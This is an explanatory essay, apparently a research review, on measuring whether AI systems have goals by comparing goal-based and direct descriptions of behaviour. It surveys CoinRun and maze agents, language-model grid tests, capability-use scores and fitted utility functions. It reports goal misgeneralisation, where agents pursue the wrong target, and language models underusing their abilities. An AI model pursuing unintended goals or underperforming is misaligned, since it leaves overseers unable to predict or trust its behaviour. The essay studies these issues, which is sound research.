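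Xu and Rivera trained the classifier on models fine-tuned on one collection of problems and tested it on models fine-tuned on another. It rated the one-token models as the sparsest, the ten-token models next and the dense models last. They report accuracy above 70% for the dense loss, compared with 50% for guessing between two labels. In a preliminary check, the classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation as sparse with about 66% accuracy. Direct preference optimisation trains on preferences between whole replies and gives one signal per text.

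The classifier probably detects the training loss rather than a goal. Because the scored tokens are chosen at random, the sparse loss equals the dense loss on average. Both push the model towards the same predictions, but the sparse loss is noisier. Nothing in the experiment gives one group of models a goal that the other lacks. Xu and Rivera associated sparsity with goals because earning a sparse reward in a game can require a long plan.

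They acknowledge that their classifier may be picking up quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that they haven't shown it works on other types of model. Because the classifier reads activations, it could also give different scores to two models that write identical replies. This version of the method therefore predicts how a model was trained instead of measuring how briefly a goal describes its behaviour. A more informative experiment would keep the loss the same and vary whether success depends on planning.

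### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues use the agent and device mixtures to define goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Under their definition, the system must earn a low reward in the new environment, and the agent mixture must, on average, give its behaviour there a higher probability than the device mixture does. If the reward is low but the device mixture gives the higher probability, the system has lost its capability instead. The agent mixture also shows which goals best explain the behaviour.

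Langosco and colleagues mention that behaviour under each candidate reward could be predicted by training a new network on that reward and recording what it does. The new network would be an attractive planner because it would share many tendencies with the network under test. However, one of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so one run for each of 400 goals would take 12,000 hours. They call this option intractable in practice.

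The researchers calculated the mixtures only for scripted paths on a grid. For their trained networks, the evidence of a goal comes from changing the environment and observing how the networks behave. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

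The agent's goal might have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. A utility function taken from those estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

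CoinRun is an awkward case for the formal definition, because "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" is a short direct description. If that description predicted the agent's moves as well as a goal did, the agent would count as a device, and its failure would not be goal misgeneralisation in the formal sense. Nobody seems to have calculated whether the direct description or the goal-based one is shorter.

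A maze agent from the same paper is a better candidate. It learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when the cheese was moved, it still went to that corner, even in mazes it had never seen. A simple reaction such as following the left-hand wall can also get through many mazes, but it goes down dead ends, so it would predict a direct route badly. Suppose the agent made 4,000 moves in 100 mazes, each with one best direction out of four, and took the best one 95% of the time. Encoding the moves with the corner as the goal would take about 1,460 bits, compared with 8,000 if all four directions were treated as equally likely. Adding 1,000 bits for a planner and 10 for the corner gives about 2,470. An imitator with 8-bit weights would need fewer than about 310 of them to give a shorter description, even if it predicted every move correctly.

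In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. Predicting that it follows colour saves about half a bit per trial, or 51 bits in total, far more than it takes to specify colour instead of shape. But this only compares two goals, and a reaction such as "turn towards yellow" might predict the choices equally well.

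### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which receives a map of a grid as text and moves towards a goal square one step at a time. The researchers used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with anything from no walls to a full maze, and compared each move with those of an optimal route-finder. Accuracy was lower on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring particular directions or layouts.

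The researchers also added keys to the grids. In one grid the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and in another the key was useless. A third grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with the same grid without the key. The last column below estimates how much the goal shortens a description of the moves, assuming one best move at each step and a constant error rate. A goal can save at most 2 bits a move.

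| Grid | Moves that were optimal | Estimated saving per move |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 98.7% | 1.88 bits |
| Useless key | 97.2% | 1.77 bits |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 76.0% | 0.82 bits |
| Two routes, no key | 74.3% | 0.77 bits |

The stated goal therefore predicts the model's moves well, especially on the first two grids. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in that grid went towards the key. The 75% is hard to interpret because the paper gives no chance rate for comparison. Mentioning the key saves about half a bit per mistake if only one of the three possible wrong moves leads towards it, but almost nothing if two do. The choice between equal routes is clearer evidence that the key had an effect, because the model took the route with the key about two-thirds of the time.

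These experiments measure how well a goal predicts the model's moves. They don't compare the goal with a direct description of the behaviour, such as a small network trained to imitate those moves, so they can't show that the goal is the briefest explanation.

The researchers also trained probes, which are small networks that read information out of a model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The behavioural tests treat a sensible move based on a false belief as a random mistake. Running the planner on the decoded map instead of the true one could help with this. The probe would have to learn to recover the grid without seeing the moves, since otherwise the decoded beliefs could contain the policy.

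### How fully a model uses its abilities

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

The tasks involve building towers from a set of three to five virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To test how well the model measures, the researchers first ask it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by someone who makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

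With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.2 cm, but its towers average 15.9 cm. It gains 0.9 cm over random choice, out of the 1.2 cm its measuring skill would allow, so its score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Two of those readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the measurement error.

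Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. No model solved the planning and building task perfectly, but these two scored very highly for goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

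This measures how fully a model uses its capabilities, not how briefly its behaviour can be described. A fixed script that measures every block twenty times and then stacks the tallest two would do as well as its measurements allow, even though a few lines of code describe it completely. A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing an additional goal. Developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short, and a utility function that rewards tall towers but subtracts a little for every measurement might predict very well the behaviour of a model that takes few measurements. The paper notes that it tests only the goal given in the prompt.

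### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, without first giving the models a goal. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second option, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

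They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The fitted functions predicted choices they hadn't been fitted to, and did so more accurately for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Random preferences would give 25%.

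The fit is informative because the utility function can't refer to the pair or to the model's answer. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a table of preferences takes 124,750 bits, one per pair. A ranking of the outcomes takes only about 3,770 bits, so very few possible tables match any ranking. Describing real choices would also require a list of exceptions to the ranking. If the ranking predicted 90% of the pairs, the exceptions would take about 58,500 bits, and the total would still be about half the length of the table.

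A utility function can therefore compress a model's stated preferences, but a ranking alone isn't evidence of a goal. Any rule that scores each option separately produces a ranking. For example, if a program always chose the option with more letters, its choices would contain no cycles (ties aside), and a utility function would fit them perfectly. A fair direct description here would be a simple predictor of the choices from the wording, such as one based on how pleasant each outcome sounds.

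Two of the other experiments are harder to explain that way. In 20 invented scenarios, larger models valued starting points according to where they were likely to lead, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense, but they tested what models say they would choose, not whether the models act over many steps to bring about the outcomes they prefer.

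### Recovering the reward behind fine-tuning

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposes testing inverse reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned language model whose reward is already known. The researchers train a reward model to score text for toxicity, fine-tune a language model to earn high scores from it, and then try to recover the reward from the language model alone. They can compare the recovered reward with the real one, which is impossible when a model's goal is unknown.

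*IR³* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model π with the model before fine-tuning, π₀. It assumes that

π(reply | prompt) = π₀(reply | prompt) × exp(R(prompt, reply)) / Z(prompt)

where R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If fine-tuning made one reply eight times as likely and left another unchanged, the first reply's reward is higher by ln 8, or 2.1. Calculating Z directly would mean adding up a term for every possible reply. The method avoids this by showing a reward network one reply from the fine-tuned model and several from the original, all to the same prompt, and training it to pick out the fine-tuned one. Z is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. As with Xu and Rivera's classifier, telling two sources apart is enough to estimate a ratio of probabilities.

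A reward of this form exists for almost any change to a model, including random noise added to its weights. Finding one therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning gave the model a goal. *IR³* acknowledges the related problem that many rewards can produce the same policy. The reward can be used to predict the effect of fine-tuning, but it would be evidence of a goal only if it took fewer bits to describe than the change in behaviour.

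### The missing comparison

No one seems to have computed the full comparison between goal-based and direct descriptions for a large model. A version of MEG for trained networks doesn't seem to exist either.

Fine-tuned models may be the easiest place to start, because both descriptions can use the original model without counting its bits. The direct description could be the change in the weights. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a much smaller set of adjustments. Four million adjustments at 16 bits each would take 64 million bits. The goal-based description could be a sentence such as "the reply contains no insults", which takes about 230 bits at 8 bits a character. The planner could draw many replies from the original model, use the same model to score them against the sentence, and favour those with high scores.

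That would greatly overstate the saving, because the adjustments are a poor direct description for the same reason raw weights are. A better one is the instruction "reply without insults", placed before the prompt. It is about as short as the goal. If it reproduces the fine-tuned model's replies as well as the goal does, the goal saves nothing, and the model is a borderline case like the thermostat. The goal-based description would be clearly better only if searching for replies that meet the goal predicted the fine-tuned model's replies more accurately than giving the original model the instruction.

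## Judging what a result shows

A large saving in bits doesn't always indicate a goal, and a system can have a goal without producing any saving. The table lists four results that are easy to misread.

| Result | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A goal is far shorter than a table of moves | A fixed reaction is shorter still | Add simple rules to the direct descriptions, then block the usual move |
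| High MEG for a known utility function | The system minimises the function | Look at the sign of β |
| Several goals give almost the same total length | They recommend the same moves | Find a situation where they recommend different moves |
| No goal shortens the description of a capable system | The goal is complicated or depends on an instruction, or the system has little memory | Lengthen the record, include the instruction, or compare the system's success with the best its memory allows |

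### Simple policies without a goal

Suppose a robot on the 100 by 100 grid always moves up. A table of its moves from the 9,900 squares below the top row takes 19,800 bits. The goal "reach the top row" takes 6.6 bits, because there are 100 rows to choose from, and a planner given that goal predicts all of those moves. Even if the planner takes 1,000 bits, the goal-based description is about 18,800 bits shorter than the table. But the rule "always move up" predicts the same moves in 2 bits without a planner, so it is shorter than both.

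Shah was responding to a proposal that low Kolmogorov complexity is what distinguishes goal-directed policies. He noted that a policy that always chooses action A has extremely low complexity, but he would not call it goal-directed. The proposal's author agreed, mainly because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can keep choosing A if circumstances change.

One can also put a wall above the robot, which works even if nobody has thought of the right rule to add to the direct descriptions. A robot whose goal is to reach the top row will go round the wall, while one that always moves up will keep pushing against it.

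A short description also doesn't show how strongly a system optimises for its goal. A quantilizer, a proposed kind of agent, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. Its policy takes only a few more bits to describe than a maximiser's, because the description only has to add the size of the fraction. But with 1,000 options, knowing the goal shortens the record of each choice by 10 bits for a maximiser and only 3.3 bits for a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth.

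### Opposite goals and equivalent goals

A content recommender that scores high on MEG with respect to its users' well-being may be reliably improving their well-being or reliably damaging it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends giving both the same score, because the measure is meant to reflect how unlikely the policy's performance is to be an accident. It also suggests distinguishing them by making the score negative whenever the policy achieves less utility than random choice would. A mouse that gets the cheese only 20% of the time would then score −0.19 instead of 0.19. The sign is already available from the calculation, since the best-fitting β is negative in the same cases.

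The fix makes no difference when the utility function is unknown, because the search can return the negated function, which gives the same policy a positive score. One then has to inspect the fitted function to find out whether the recommender helps or harms its users.

Descriptions that attribute different goals or beliefs can also be equally short and fit the behaviour equally well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. This person might believe it is in the bedroom, in a cupboard or just on some flat surface. Many such attributions predict the same behaviour in the situations that matter, and there may be no fact about which is correct. The problem is worse when goals and beliefs are both unknown. We can assume that a dog wants food and infer from its actions whether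 it believes there is any nearby, but we often can't assume we know an AI system's goals.

More of the same behaviour won't separate two goals if the same actions are best for both. Suppose a system takes the best of four actions 90% of the time and makes each of the three possible mistakes equally often. One choice where the goals have different best actions will usually change the odds between them by a factor of 27 (0.9 divided by 1/30), but any number of choices where the best action is the same will leave the odds unchanged. If no feasible situation separates the goals, the result should include both. Kosoy hopes that a sufficiently goal-directed policy is enough to determine its goal, but nobody has proved this.

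### Capable systems that fail the test

A complicated goal takes many bits to describe, so including it shortens the total description only when the record of behaviour is long. Suppose the goal takes 5,000 bits and the planner 1,000, and the system again takes the best of four actions 90% of the time. Knowing the goal saves 1.37 bits a choice compared with guessing, so the goal-based description is shorter only after about 4,400 choices. After 1,000 choices it is still about 4,600 bits too long, however capable the system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a lack of evidence doesn't establish a lack of goals. Likewise, a system may have goals even if its record is too short for the goal-based description to be the shorter one.

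A system that follows instructions can also score low because the utility function is not allowed to depend on the instruction. For example, a robot hears "red" or "blue", equally often, and fetches the ball of that colour. If the utility function can depend only on which ball the robot fetches, no function predicts its choices better than guessing, and the robot scores 0. It gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats when the function can also depend on the instruction.

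An agent with limited memory can pursue a goal even when its behaviour gives no sign of it. McGregor and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In a simple version, a driver gets home only by passing the first exit and taking the second, but the exits look identical and the driver can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off fails, and so does always going straight on. Tossing a coin at each exit works one time in four, which is the best a driver without memory can do. This driver pursues the goal as well as possible, yet the goal predicts the driver's choices no better than guessing.

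### What depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues hold that whether to call a system an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of description. Differences in prior odds are harmless if the result is reported in bits, because readers can then apply their own odds. For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, Orseau and colleagues started from even odds and ended at about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. An observer who started at 1,000 to 1 against a goal would end at roughly even odds, but would agree that the goal shortens the description by 9.9 bits. Disagreement about which goals and devices to include is more serious, because it changes the number of bits.

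Which description is useful also depends on the observer's computing power. In an example from the discussion of Shah's objection, 50,000 bytes of code train a chess network with a billion bytes of weights, and the part that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes. An observer with unlimited time can use the training code as a description of the network, because running it for a year reproduces the weights. An observer who has to predict the next move within a minute doesn't have time for that, and must either use the weights or assume that the network's goal is to win and work out a good move.

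For Dennett, goals can still be real. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract objects that belong in science because they are useful. He contrasts these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but probably of no value to any theory. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot is similar, since it fits the robot's behaviour perfectly but doesn't help anyone predict anything.

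A critic might still say that talk of goals is only a useful way to describe what are really mechanical devices. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of calling a system an agent is at least good evidence that it is one, though this won't persuade a critic who rejects the criterion. The paper also reports the objection that an AI system's outputs can't generally be trusted to reflect stable internal states that function as beliefs.

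### Behaviour and mechanism

Some AI safety researchers want evidence of what happens inside a system. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Richard Ngo defines an agent's goals in terms of the agent's own concepts, which may concern its thoughts, rules of conduct or outcomes in the world. A utility function that covers only outcomes in the world could miss goals about thoughts or conduct.

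The opposing view in philosophy is interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to Donald Davidson and Dennett. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires, without knowing the system's internal structure.

Shah's comparison of two noughts and crosses players shows what a purely behavioural test can miss. One player searches through the possible continuations, and the other follows a long list of if-then rules that produces the same moves. If the winning condition changes, only the first player still wins. A behavioural test can detect this difference if it includes games with changed rules, because the players then make different moves. The same search program works for every version of the game, while the other player needs a new list for each. Evidence about the mechanism is therefore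 most valuable when nobody can try the relevant changes in advance.

If goal-directedness required an internal search, AlphaGo's policy network would not qualify, but Orseau and colleagues argue that an entirely reactive system can still strongly invite a description in terms of goals. Shah also doubts that a search is either necessary or sufficient. He considers many people goal-directed without supposing that they choose their actions by consulting a goal built into the brain. And a program that searches through its actions for ones that begin with the letter A need not be goal-directed. Internal evidence can also mislead, and the CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were misleading about where it would stop.

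*Measuring Goal-Directedness* says that understanding a network's algorithm might reveal which variables its goals involve and how it would behave in new situations. It describes this research as ambitious but still in its infancy, and considers behavioural methods more practical for now. Its authors hope to combine the two approaches by letting the utility function depend on the network's hidden states. They would need to check that those states don't already encode the chosen action, because otherwise the utility function could reward whatever the network does, as Shah's does.

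### Whether agents form a separate class

McGregor and colleagues ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and take no position on which systems truly are agents. Their theory therefore covers thermostats, even if thermostats aren't truly agents. They assume the observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Even then, their theorem about contrived goals and beliefs applies to every deterministic policy, so collecting more behaviour can't rule agency out. A policy that involves chance has at least a trivial interpretation, such as one with a goal that is met equally often whatever the system does.

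In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that anyone could, even in principle, separate agents and non-agents into well-defined classes. They describe Orseau and his co-authors as assuming that such classes already exist.

This is a good objection to sorting systems into two classes, but a weaker one to comparing descriptions. Orseau and colleagues write that one can describe every physical system either way, and ask how much sense each description makes. Their calculation uses two weighted sets of models and doesn't require two kinds of system. The theorem also doesn't show that the contrived goal and beliefs can be described briefly, and for most policies they can't be. But it does mean that a 92% probability of being an agent shouldn't be read as a 92% chance of belonging to a separate class of things.

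McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. Comparing description lengths is one way to add this distinction.

An observer who misjudges an agent's goal can also misjudge its beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once and can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case action A would bring a second success. There is a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case only action B would bring a first. The agent should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who assumed that it valued every success would wrongly conclude that it thought it probably hadn't succeeded yet.

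In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's internal workings are consistent with those of a rational agent. They reject the assumption that a system counts as an agent when treating it as one improves predictions. Their approach requires knowing the system's workings, which they admit is a strong assumption.

The observer imagines a world with hidden states and rewards, then interprets each internal state of the machine as a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if every input changes those probabilities as Bayes' rule requires and every output is the best action given the current probabilities. The imagined world needn't resemble the real one, since an agent can reason consistently from false beliefs.

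In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. They interpret m as the machine's confidence that the world is in the first of two hidden states. Suppose m is 0, so the machine outputs 1. In the imagined world, both hidden states are then equally likely at the next step. An input of 1 has a probability of 1/5 in the first state and 3/5 in the second. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, in the first state. The machine's update formula, 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, also gives 0.25.

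However, consistency alone excludes very little. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world that sends random inputs, changes state exactly as the machine does, and gives a reward of 1 for whatever the machine outputs in each state. The machine then always has correct beliefs about this world and acts optimally. Ruling out such worlds again requires a preference for short descriptions. The definition is also too strict, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and so excludes any system that only approximates it.

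### Whether capable systems have simple goals

Even with a perfect test, we wouldn't know in advance which systems to expect to have goals. A researcher defending utility theory in an online debate made the separate, empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents, and that these agents will not merely have simple policies. If that is true, utility theory is informative even about systems nobody has built yet.

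The researcher's main evidence was human behaviour. When people face an unusual situation and have time to think, simple goals and beliefs probably predict their actions better than simple habits do. If habits and norms predicted people well enough, we probably wouldn't have started describing each other in terms of goals too. Hubinger and his co-authors give a reason to expect something similar in machines. They argue that a preference for compact models during training favours optimisers, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses.

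The researcher was unsure what argument supported the claim. The usual consistency arguments for utility functions don't mention simplicity, though someone might be able to add it. The other side objected that many people follow moral rules such as "don't lie", which are very complicated to express as utility functions. The researcher largely agreed, since such rules apply directly to actions, and thought that a simple policy often describes a realistic agent better than a utility function does.

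The description-length test doesn't establish the claim, because it measures one system at a time and the claim is about a trend across systems. The usual ways of measuring capability also favour the claim. People call a system capable when it succeeds at tasks such as winning at chess, and most of these tasks have short descriptions. Any system chosen for its success at them will therefore have at least one short goal that it achieves well. A capable system without a simple goal would also be hard to distinguish from one whose simple goal the search had failed to find.

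Mazeika and his co-authors found that utility functions predict the stated choices of larger language models more accurately than those of smaller ones. This is the closest evidence so far, but they measured accuracy rather than description length. A more direct study would train systems of increasing capability, partly on tasks where success takes thousands of bits to define, and measure whether the goal's advantage over the best simple rule grows. Nobody seems to have done this yet.
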